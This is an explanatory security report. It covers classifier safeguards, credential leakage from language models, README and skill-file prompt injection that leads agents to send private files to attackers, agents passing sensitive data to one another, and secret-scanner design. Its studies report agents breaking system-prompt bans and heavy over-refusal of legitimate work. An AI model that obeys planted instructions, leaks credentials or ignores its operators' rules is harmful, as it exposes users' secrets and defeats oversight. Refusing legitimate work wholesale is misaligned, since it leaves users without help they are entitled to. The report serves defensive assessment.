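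A false alarm does less harm when the flagged request goes to a fallback model, because the security team still gets its hardening plan, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic can therefore set a stricter threshold than it could if every flag ended in a refusal. But the fallback model also receives the truly harmful requests, so it needs good enough safeguards of its own. paddo writes that in Anthropic's own attack evaluations for the 5.1 release, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An assessor should test the whole chain and count a harmful answer as a failure whichever model wrote it.

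In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The drop could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the percentages alone cannot show this. Without the original number of blocks, users also can't calculate how likely a request for a runbook is to be blocked.

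Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Opus 5.5 in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company temporarily left a wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false positives. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In agentic tests without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The classifiers therefore have to stop more of the attacks that an earlier model might have refused by itself.

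OpenAI has used a different first stage. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Document form should matter less to the first check, because a runbook for growing bacteria is as clearly about biology as a question about growing them. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get past the safeguards, so it can ignore most ordinary biology questions.

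A topic filter would save less computation for a company whose customers work in cybersecurity, because nearly all their requests would be on the sensitive topic and the more compute-intensive classifier would have to read almost everything. It would also have to distinguish a document that helps someone fix a weakness from one that helps someone exploit it. The difference often depends on how much working detail the document gives and who is asking.

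These designs protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company first deployed models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. An assessor should therefore check which accounts, products and internal tools send their traffic through a classifier before relying on its measured accuracy.

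## How credentials can end up in a model's answer

Anthropic trained its exchange classifiers to recognise dangerous knowledge, which a leaked password doesn't contain. To protect credentials, an operator needs to know where the model could get them. A real credential in an answer can come from the model's training data, from text the model received with the conversation, or from something an agent read through its tools.

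### Keys memorised from training data

A model can reproduce a working key from its training data only if the training text contained the key, the model learned it well enough to reproduce every character, and the owner has not since cancelled it.

Developers often leave credentials in public code. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, cite earlier research that found them in more than 100,000 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Training treats these keys like any other text. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the probability that it writes a whole key *s* after a piece of configuration text *c* is

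p(s | c) = p(s₁ | c) · p(s₂ | c, s₁) · … · p(sₘ | c, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁)

Here *s₁* to *sₘ* are the tokens of the key. These probabilities tend to rise each time the same key follows the same context in training. If a key is 12 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, it writes the whole key about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). At a probability of 0.5 per token, it does so about once in 4,000 attempts. A key with one wrong character doesn't work, so a key the model has only partly learned is rarely a danger.

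The formula also explains why such leaks appear in configuration text. In training data, keys usually follow a provider's name, a service address or a variable name, and seldom follow conversation. Zhao and colleagues describe these names and addresses as distinctive anchors for memorisation. When a user asks for a configuration snippet, the model writes those anchors itself, and the most likely continuation is whatever usually followed them in training, which in tutorials is often a placeholder.

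Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this as the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation, and adds that larger models memorise more, after fewer repetitions. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), doubling the number of copies more than doubles the memorisation. Models seldom memorise text that has few copies. In one experiment the survey cites, models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the data with duplicates removed.

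In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on how repetition affects memorisation. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and added passages repeated up to 256 times to some models' training data. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training set, so a model is more likely to memorise a password that appears once in a small set than once in a large one. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. The passages included book excerpts, biographies and chats but no configuration files, though some biographies contained long random identifiers, which are similar to keys.

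These findings don't establish how much a commercial model memorises. Its size makes memorisation easier, but it also trains on far more text, so each key is a smaller share of its training data.

### Real, invented and example keys

A configuration file with an empty value looks unfinished, so a model with no key to reproduce will often fill in the value anyway. It may use a placeholder such as `YOUR_API_KEY`, or a dummy key that a company has published for examples, such as Amazon's `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. It may also invent a string with the prefix, length and characters that a real key would have.

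A key that a model invents almost certainly won't work. A Google API key has four fixed characters followed by 35 others, each with 64 possible values, which allows 64³⁵, or about 10⁶³, different keys. Even if ten billion of them were live, a random string in the right format would match a live key less than once in 10⁵³ attempts. A working key in an answer is therefore almost certainly a copy, but the format alone doesn't show whether a key was copied or invented.

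Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, looked for a difference in the probabilities. They collected public code files that contained common types of key, removed the keys, and had models complete the code. They tested each result with the service where possible and otherwise searched for it on GitHub. A match on GitHub counted as real unless it was only a usage example.

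Researchers compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all written by the code model StarCoder2-15B. For real keys, the model's token probabilities were low for the first few tokens and then rose quickly. By the tenth token, they were above 0.9 for all 100 real Google keys, while those for invented keys were mostly scattered between 0 and 0.9.

A high probability shows that the model has memorised a string, but the string may still be a placeholder. On another model, DeepSeek-Coder, the researchers' detector was right only 47% of the time when it marked a token as part of a real key. They attribute this to a published example key that the model had memorised.

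Nie and colleagues also used these patterns to steer five open code models towards real keys. The table sums the paper's separate results across all five models.

| Types of key | Attempts | Plausible keys | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common types | 6,000 | 2,684 | 1,076 |
| Eight further types | 4,000 | 1,139 | 81 |

If all the confirmed keys were among the plausible ones, about 40% of the plausible keys of common types were real, compared with 7% for the other types. The test conditions made leaks more likely because the models received the code that had originally surrounded each key. Someone who just asks for a configuration snippet doesn't supply that code, so the share of real keys in everyday answers is probably lower.

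A credential counted as "real" if it matched one on GitHub, even if its owner had cancelled it and it no longer worked. The models most often reproduced a test key for the payment company Stripe, and some other types were only IDs that need a separate secret to work. However, the count excludes memorised keys that had expired and disappeared from GitHub. Amazon's key IDs were the most common of the eight further types on GitHub, but the five models together produced only 11 real ones. The researchers think the models had mostly memorised the published example instead.

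### Accidental and deliberate disclosure

Rabin, McGregor and Judd measured accidental and deliberate disclosure separately in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), because most people who ask for documentation aren't looking for someone else's credentials. They studied two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the two versions of the Dolma dataset used to train them. Because the dataset is public, they could check whether sensitive information in an answer had been in the training data.

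The researchers checked whether the models disclosed email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys. To test for accidental disclosure, they gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks. To test for deliberate disclosure, they used code from the training data with the sensitive parts removed, which simulated an attacker who already knew some of that data.

With ten attempts per task, the older model disclosed something sensitive in 0.54% of ordinary tasks and the newer one in 0.1%. Deliberate disclosure rose from about 1.9% to 2.41%, so measuring only one of the two risks would not have shown that they moved in opposite directions.

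None of the 2,897 ordinary tasks produced a secret key, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would matter to a service with millions of users. The tasks, which included converting units and calculating the properties of shapes, also gave the models little reason to write a key. The result is reassuring for that kind of work, but it doesn't show that models would leave keys out when asked for configuration files.

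The newer dataset had 65% fewer code snippets with secret keys than the older one, but the newer model disclosed keys at a higher rate under the most effective type of prompt. Rabin and colleagues conclude that reducing the amount of sensitive data is not enough to reduce exposure. However, their subgroups contain at most a few dozen disclosures each, and the rate covers only the keys still in the data. A higher rate among far fewer keys can still mean fewer leaks in total, so the finding is not an argument against cleaning training data.

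The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. Zhao and colleagues report that memorised credentials can also leak from commercial models whose users see only the generated text.

### Keys in the system prompt or the conversation

A model can also copy a key from text supplied with the request. The key then needs to appear only once in that text and doesn't have to be in the training data. It is also more likely to still be valid, because people usually supply keys for work they are currently doing.

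*WildCode Revisited* (2025) provides evidence that users do this. The researchers searched coding conversations for strings that resembled keys, checked 209 flagged conversations by hand, and found actual secrets in 111. In 84 of these, the user had supplied the secret, but some conversations were repeats, so they contained only 34 different keys. The researchers did not publish the list of keys because some were still in use when the paper was written.

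A user who pastes in a key and gets it back in a configuration file has so far shared it only with the service. The key may leak later if the user saves the file in a shared folder or publishes it. A key in the system prompt is more dangerous because the person reading the answer is usually not the person who supplied the key. If the furniture shop's customer asks for a settings page, the model can leak the discount code just by copying it from the system prompt into the answer.

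An assessor can tell whether a model copied a key or memorised it by putting a new, random dummy key in the system prompt. No training data can contain this key, so if it appears in an answer, the model must have copied it from the prompt. If a different key appears, the model has memorised it or made it up.

### Answers that carry information without stating it

A model can refuse to state a secret and still reveal some of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number of one to eight digits in the system prompts of eight commercial models, with an instruction to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks and trained small language models to guess the number from the answers.

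The best method recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For eight-digit numbers, the highest result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 also leaked substantially.

GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted best. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither exceeded chance with numbers of four or more digits. But they also report that all eight models except GPT-5.4 nano revealed the first digit of an eight-digit number more than 30% of the time. That includes Grok 4.1 Fast, so its resistance was probably incomplete. All these figures come from the task that revealed the most for each model and length, so they are best cases for an attacker. Structured lists of numbers leaked most, while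 open-ended writing and conversation leaked almost nothing in the two-digit tests.

The proposed explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it even where it could appear by chance. The researchers measure this as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

*P(secret)* is how often the protected number appears among the model's numbers of that length, and *P(uniform)* is how often it would appear if all numbers of that length were equally likely. For two digits, *P(uniform)* is 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so the protected number made up only about 0.37% of its two-digit numbers. Over many answers, that gap can reveal which number the model is avoiding.

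Suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of this correlation came from the difference between leaky and resistant models, and suppression did not reliably predict which of the leaky models leaked most. A test with several numbers in the context gives better support for the link, because the protected number could be recovered from the leaky models while guesses at the other numbers stayed close to chance.

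Firmer instructions often made the leak worse. The table shows the share of digits recovered from two-digit numbers, where chance is 10%.

| Model | One-line instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 29.6% |

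Each figure is based on only ten secret numbers, and the researchers trained the guessing models on a different instruction, so small differences mean little. The study also does not show that a short instruction protects the number just as well when a customer asks for it outright, so an operator shouldn't respond by weakening the ban.

Checks that look for the secret in the text cannot detect this leak. In a further test, the researchers used real users' requests and a one-digit secret, then removed every digit from the answers. They still identified the secret 61.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6.

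These numbers contain far less information than a typical API key. Four random digits contain about 13 bits, while the 35 variable characters of a Google key contain 210. The attacker must also know the model and the secret's length, and the system prompt must single out the value as protected. The study did not test ordinary API keys, but a short PIN or discount code would be more exposed than an API key. In a separate experiment, crafted messages could make two of the models output much longer numbers in disguised form.

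### Keys an agent can read through its tools

An agent can disclose a key that nobody put in its prompt. For this to happen, a working credential must be somewhere the agent's programs can read it, a tool must return the credential as text, and the model must repeat that text or send it elsewhere.

Many agents meet the first condition by default. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that skills, which are add-ons containing written instructions and sometimes scripts, often run directly on the user's computer. The scripts have the same access as the program that runs them, including access to environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) and `.env` files, where developers commonly keep keys.

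The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs of credential handling, ran the suspicious skills in an isolated environment with dummy credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found problems in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 contained developer mistakes.

The most common mistake was leaving in debugging messages, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) in the non-malicious skills. Programmers often print values to see what a script is doing. If one of those values is a key, an ordinary program might show it only on the developer's own screen, but agent software passes the printed text to the model. The key then enters the model's context, and the model can repeat it when someone asks.

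For example, the furniture shop might use an agent whose stock-checking script prints `connected with key DEMO-KEY-EXAMPLE`. An employee asks the agent to run the script and write a troubleshooting runbook. Good runbooks show the output that staff should expect, so the agent may include the whole line, including the key. The employee did nothing suspicious, and the key was never in the system prompt.

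Chen and colleagues judged that someone could exploit the leak in 466 of the 520 affected skills, usually during routine use and without special permissions. They sampled skills from the marketplace without regard to how often people use them, so the 3.1% is not the chance that a given agent will leak a key. An exposed key also reaches an answer only if the model repeats it.

After disclosure, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a key was written directly into a skill's code. But keys removed from 107 original projects survived in more than 50 independent copies. In such cases, deleting the key from the code is not enough, and the owner also has to cancel it.

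An agent may also hand over a key because a message deceives it, for example with planted instructions. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests agents with phishing messages, and every model leaked sensitive information. When the task called for the agent to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%. When the agent acted more independently, every model leaked less but wrongly refused far more legitimate work. For Claude Opus 4.8, leaks fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. An agent that refuses so much legitimate work would be of little use to the shop, which is a good reason to keep credentials where the model can't read them.

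## How documents can instruct an agent to disclose data

Suppose a developer at the furniture shop asks a coding agent to install a stock-tracking package by following its README, the introductory document included with most software projects. Most of the steps are ordinary, but an outsider has added one that makes the agent send the shop's settings file, including its keys, to an outside address. The developer's request is honest, and the agent can truthfully report that it installed the package, so checking only the request and the final answer would reveal nothing wrong.

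### Why setup instructions are hard to police

A filter can look for instructions in an email that an agent has to summarise, because they are out of place there. But a README is full of instructions, and the user has asked the agent to carry them out. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, point out that skill files consist entirely of instructions, so separating instructions from data doesn't help. A filter would have to tell harmful instructions from useful ones, and the same step can be either. For example, copying every document to a central server could be a sensible backup or theft, depending on whether the company or a stranger runs the server.

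Legitimate setup also involves much of what a thief would do, such as reading settings, running downloaded code and contacting outside services. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examines why several skill detectors raise false alarms. Access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36% of the findings behind the false alarms, and in nearly half of those findings the skill was using a service in the normal way. One skill that makes phone calls failed a check because it sent its API key to the company that issued it. Another detector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for developers, because someone might compromise the download source.

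### What ReadSecBench measured

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow planted instructions in setup documents. Their test set, ReadSecBench, has README files from 500 GitHub projects, split evenly among Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. In each file's setup or requirements section, one annotator added an instruction meant to get a private file off the user's computer, and two others checked that it looked plausible there.

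The researchers varied the wording, the number of links between the README and the instruction, and the kind of action, which could be a system command, a task in an ordinary application or a message to another person. Most tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use a terminal, open files and reach the internet. An attempt counted as successful only if the private file reached a server the researchers controlled.

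The agent sent the file in up to 85% of trials. The rate stayed high regardless of the programming language or where the instruction appeared in the file. The kind of action mattered more. Across all link depths, the agent transferred the file by system command in 34 of 42 trials and uploaded it through an application in 31 of 42, but emailed it in only 8 of 42. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to be more cautious about email than about file transfers. If so, its refusals depend partly on how familiar the danger looks, as they seem to in conversation.

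In a separate simulation, four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of trials. No data could leave the simulation, so these rates are not comparable with the 85%.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Schmotz and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2025 with plainly harmful instructions in skill files, such as an instruction to delete all the user's files. In single attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 15.9%, and GPT-5.2 followed 18.3%. Gemini 3 Flash followed 62.2%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed 68.3%. When the harm depended on context, as with the backup server, even Haiku carried out 41.0%. But without a rule about the server, some of those actions could have been legitimate, so not all of them are clear failures.

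### How well people and detectors noticed

Kao and colleagues asked 15 people, mostly students in technical fields, to each review three README files for clarity. None identified the planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reviewers reported nothing unusual. In 18 they commented only on grammar or odd phrasing, and in three they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate.

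The researchers didn't mention security because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading, so the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer looking for an attack would do. Because the study had only 15 participants, the true share of people who would notice could be as high as about 18%.

The researchers then tested automatic detectors on harmless files, files with a planted instruction, and files that linked to one. The table shows the percentage of files each detector flagged as unsafe. The last two rows show rule-based scanners.

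| Detector | Harmless file | Instruction in the README | Instruction in a linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| o3 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Code scanner | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prompt-injection scanner | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both scanners flagged harmless and harmful files equally often, so their warnings didn't help tell the two apart. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models can't detect the instructions reliably either, but some models did better in their tests than this conclusion suggests. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the instructions in the README itself with no false alarms, although the prompt only asked whether the file was safe. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests small samples, so the true false alarm rate might not be close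 to zero.

Linked files are the bigger weakness, because a detector that scans only the README can't check a page the agent will open later. To cover linked files, an operator would have to check every document when the agent opens it, which takes more compute and slows the agent down.

### Malicious skills in 2026

Attackers have used this method against real users. In February 2026, the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's computer. It found 341 malicious skills, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to get password-stealing software onto the computer. Their professional-looking documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something first. At least one other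 skill took credentials from the assistant's settings file.

Reports don't always make clear whether the agent or the user followed the instructions. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills that looked clean but told the agent to download and run outside programs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, the researcher Paul McCarty, who counted 386 malicious skills, says the attacker asks the human victim to do something that installs the malware. One publisher's skills were downloaded almost 7,000 times, but a download doesn't show that anyone completed the steps.

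OpenClaw responded by having the scanning service VirusTotal check every skill on publication and again each day. The daily checks matter because a skill can change after people install it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and only later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads by August 2026. In late November, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported similar thefts through fake add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent.

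Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco count of more than 800 on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, reported 157 among 98,380 skills from two other registries, or 0.16%. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated environments with fake credentials and manually reviewed the 762 that did something alarming. One of the two main attack strategies they identified was planting instructions for the agent in the documentation.

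Even the lower count may be too high. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* rechecks the 157 skills and confirms malicious intent in only 95. It classifies 34 as harmless and the rest as risky or unclear. The number of separate attacks is also smaller than the number of malicious skills. One actor produced more than half of the 157, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns.

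### Screening skills before installation

The most accurate detector in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* uses a language model to inspect each skill's files and compare the permissions the skill requests with its stated purpose. With the open model Qwen3.6, the detector missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. ClawHub's rule-based engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

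Whether the best detector's 6.3% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how many skills are malicious. At the 12% rate Koi found on ClawHub, about two thirds of the detector's flags would be correct. At the 0.16% rate Liu and colleagues reported, only about 2% would be. A marketplace under attack could reasonably block every flagged skill, but one with few malicious skills would have to review most flags by hand or lose thousands of useful skills.

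Scanning the code in a skill is worthwhile because attackers often combine code with text. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, found malicious code in all of its confirmed malicious skills and planted instructions in 91%, though it might have missed attacks that used only text. Schmotz and colleagues report that agents don't always inspect bundled scripts before running them, so a scanner should check those scripts as well as the main file.

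### Limiting what a document can authorise

OpenAI's rule that text in files and tool outputs has no authority works well when the agent only has to read a document. But if the agent applied the rule strictly when asked to install software from a README, it would refuse to install anything. The user has given the README some authority, and the agent has to work out how much.

Schmotz and colleagues tested whether a written policy helps. For each context-dependent instruction, they added a rule to the system prompt that either authorised or forbade the action. The table averages the results for GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini.

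| Rule in the system prompt | Agent carried out the action |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| Forbids it | 26.1% |
| Authorises it | 43.1% |

The ban reduced the actions by almost half, but the agents still broke it about a quarter of the time. They also failed to carry out most of the authorised actions, so part of the protection may come from a general tendency not to act. Language models that screened the skills before use detected most planted instructions, but many still rejected the skill when the policy explicitly allowed the action.

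A narrower rule might block less legitimate setup. The agent could follow the README's installation steps but ignore any instructions about which private files to send off the computer or where to send them. Kao and colleagues propose a similar approach, with less trust in outside documents and more scrutiny of any step that sends data or runs commands, but they didn't test it. The rule would still block some legitimate setup, such as registering a package with an online service that needs a key, unless the user gave permission separately.

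### Confirmation before data leaves

An agent can ask the user for permission before disclosing data. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a malicious skill presented as a tool for preparing projects for deployment. It collected configuration files and uploaded them to a destination labeled "team shared storage" without asking for confirmation. A prompt showing the real destination and the list of files would have given the user a chance to stop the upload.

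Kao and colleagues recommend asking users for confirmation but did not measure how much this interrupts them. Suppose an agent makes 30 outgoing connections per installation, and one installation in 1,000 contains a planted instruction. If the agent asks about every connection, users must approve about 30,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and they will probably stop reading them. If it asks only before sending out a local file or credential, and this happens in one legitimate installation in ten, users must approve about 100.

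The software around the model should write the confirmation prompt, because a deceived model might describe the transfer as a backup. Confirmation can also fail if the user is deceived. Someone who believes a skill's "Prerequisites" section, as OpenClaw users apparently did, may approve the download or run it themselves.

### Limits on network destinations

A network limit works even when both the model and the user make a mistake. Kao and colleagues tested four agent systems, and all four tried to follow the planted instructions. OpenDevin found the private file and issued the correct transfer command, which failed only because its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers attribute this failure to limited capability rather than better security, since the model was as easy to mislead as the others. But for an operator, a block that reliably keeps the file on the computer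 is a security measure, even if the model tries to send the file.

A complete block would also stop most installations, which have to download packages, so the usual compromise is a list of permitted destinations. Someone has to maintain the list, and the agent fails whenever a legitimate package needs an address that isn't on it. A permitted service that accepts uploads can still receive stolen data, so the limit should cover what the agent may send as well as which addresses it may contact. None of these studies measured how many ordinary tasks such a list would break. An operator could estimate this by recording the addresses its agents contact for a few weeks before enforcing a list.

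### Reviewing actions and internal messages

Many systems divide work between agents, and data can spread among them without appearing in the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive data in it, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive items, and the task requires three of them. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

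Detection had three stages. The first searched for unique marker strings the researchers had planted in the data, and the second for data in known formats, such as card numbers. In the third, a language model looked for paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. On a separate test, the full process wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages and missed 6.6% of leaks.

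| Where sensitive data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Their shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, data leaked internally but the final answer was clean. Data leaked in 68.9% of runs overall, so a review of final answers misses about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 / 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues write that such a review misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

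A "leak" here includes one trusted agent telling another more than the task requires, even if no outsider sees the message. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without any attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks, so planted instructions and other attacks were not the main cause. The benchmark therefore shows where a reviewer should look, but it does not measure how often documents cause disclosures. The models tested are also old. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaked in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of internal messages.

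Filtering only final answers doesn't prevent internal leaks. In a smaller test without attacks, one filter cut leaks in the answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. The researchers then built a prototype that removed unnecessary sensitive data from messages and memory as well as final answers. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When the researchers prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in another 50 scenarios, the completion rate fell to between 35% and 65%. The prototype's smaller drop in completed tasks depended on rules specifying which agent needed which item, and a real operator would have to write those rules.

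In the README attack, the data leaves through a tool, so a reviewer also has to see the commands the agent runs and the data it passes to them. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested each model in 100 scenarios and found that agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of the scenarios. System logs contained such data even more often, so an operator who records everything for review creates another store of secrets, which needs its own access limits and deletion dates.

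Credentials should be easier to catch in this traffic than most of what AgentLeak covers. About 82% of the leaks it detected were paraphrases, which only the language model could find. A thief needs an API key's exact characters, and a program can search every message and command for them.

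## How secret scanning finds credentials and what it misses

Most credentials in prompts, files and answers aren't on a list that the operator can search for, so a secret scanner has to recognise them by their format and surroundings. A typical scanner picks out strings that could be credentials and discards those that look like placeholders. Some scanners then check with the issuer whether a key still works. The last step is to block the text, remove the key, or alert someone who can cancel it.

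### Patterns with a fixed beginning

A scanner stores each known key format as a regular expression, which is a compact description of the text to match. A simple one for Amazon's access key IDs is

`AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}`

A scanning rule for Amazon access keys matches the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Ordinary prose almost never contains such a string, so the rule causes few false alarms there. But it also matches the dummy key in Amazon's documentation, `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, describe the same problem with a rule for Stripe keys, which accepted a made-up key whose variable part was a row of ones.

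The text next to a key can also affect whether a rule works. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested 24 rules from a scanner Mishra had written, using dummy credentials in twelve variants, including a YAML setting and a web address. Nineteen rules worked every time. The other five failed on some otherwise ordinary keys, and for the worst-affected type the scanner would have missed about one real key in 64. Mishra's first fix broke two of the rules in a new way, which Mishra found only by rerunning all the tests.

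Developers often test scanning rules on one or two keys in quotation marks. A language model may put a key in a settings file, a table or the middle of a sentence, so an operator should test the rules on every format its model writes.

### Entropy

Passwords and home-made keys have no fixed beginning, so many scanners also look for strings whose characters seem random. They measure this with Shannon entropy:

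H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over each distinct character *c* in the string, and *p(c)* is that character's share of the string. The result, in bits per character, is zero if all the characters are the same and highest if none repeats.

Amazon's dummy key has 20 characters. A appears three times, four letters appear twice each, and nine characters appear once:

- A: 3/20 × log₂(20/3) ≈ 0.41
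- I, O, N and E: 4 × 2/20 × log₂(10) ≈ 1.33
- The other nine: 9 × 1/20 × log₂(20) ≈ 1.94
- Total: about 3.68 bits per character

In "password", the letter s appears twice and six other letters appear once, so its entropy is 2/8 × log₂(4) + 6 × 1/8 × log₂(8) = 2.75. A scanner with an entropy threshold of 3.5 would ignore "password" and flag the dummy key, which also passed the pattern check but gives access to nothing.

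Entropy also depends on length, because a string of *n* characters can't score more than log₂ *n* bits. An eight-character password can score at most 3 bits, so at a threshold of 3.5 the scanner would miss every one, even a random one.

Long strings cause the opposite problem, because an ordinary phrase can have about the same entropy as a random-looking string. Basak and colleagues report an entropy of 4.11 for "ThisIsAReallyLongString" and 4.08 for a random-looking string of 47 characters. The formula actually gives 4.09 for the phrase and 4.12 for the other string, which reverses the order, but both pairs of values are too close for a threshold to separate them usefully. Scanners also flagged many commit IDs, the long identifiers that the version-control system Git gives to saved changes, which look random but are harmless.

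### Surrounding words

A scanner can use nearby words to identify a credential that has no distinctive format. One rule that Basak and colleagues describe looks for a string of 40 lower-case letters or digits and reports it only if "strava", the name of a fitness service, appears within 40 characters. Without that condition, the rule would match far too many other strings.

Technical documentation is full of the names that some scanners use to find credentials, which leads to false alarms. TruffleHog, a widely used open-source scanner, looked for GitLab tokens near the word "gitlab", and it reported part of a GitLab help page's web address as a token. Another scanner, Whispers, treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a sign of a secret, so it flagged placeholders such as "testkey".

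The words around a credential can also skew a test. In an early version of Mishra's experiment, the setting that held each dummy credential was named SECRET. The scanner's general rules matched that name, so the scanner seemed to catch everything despite faults in its specific rules. The problem showed up after Mishra switched to the neutral name `cfg_value`. An assessor should also use neutral names, because a model won't always label a key so clearly.

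### Placeholders and published dummy keys

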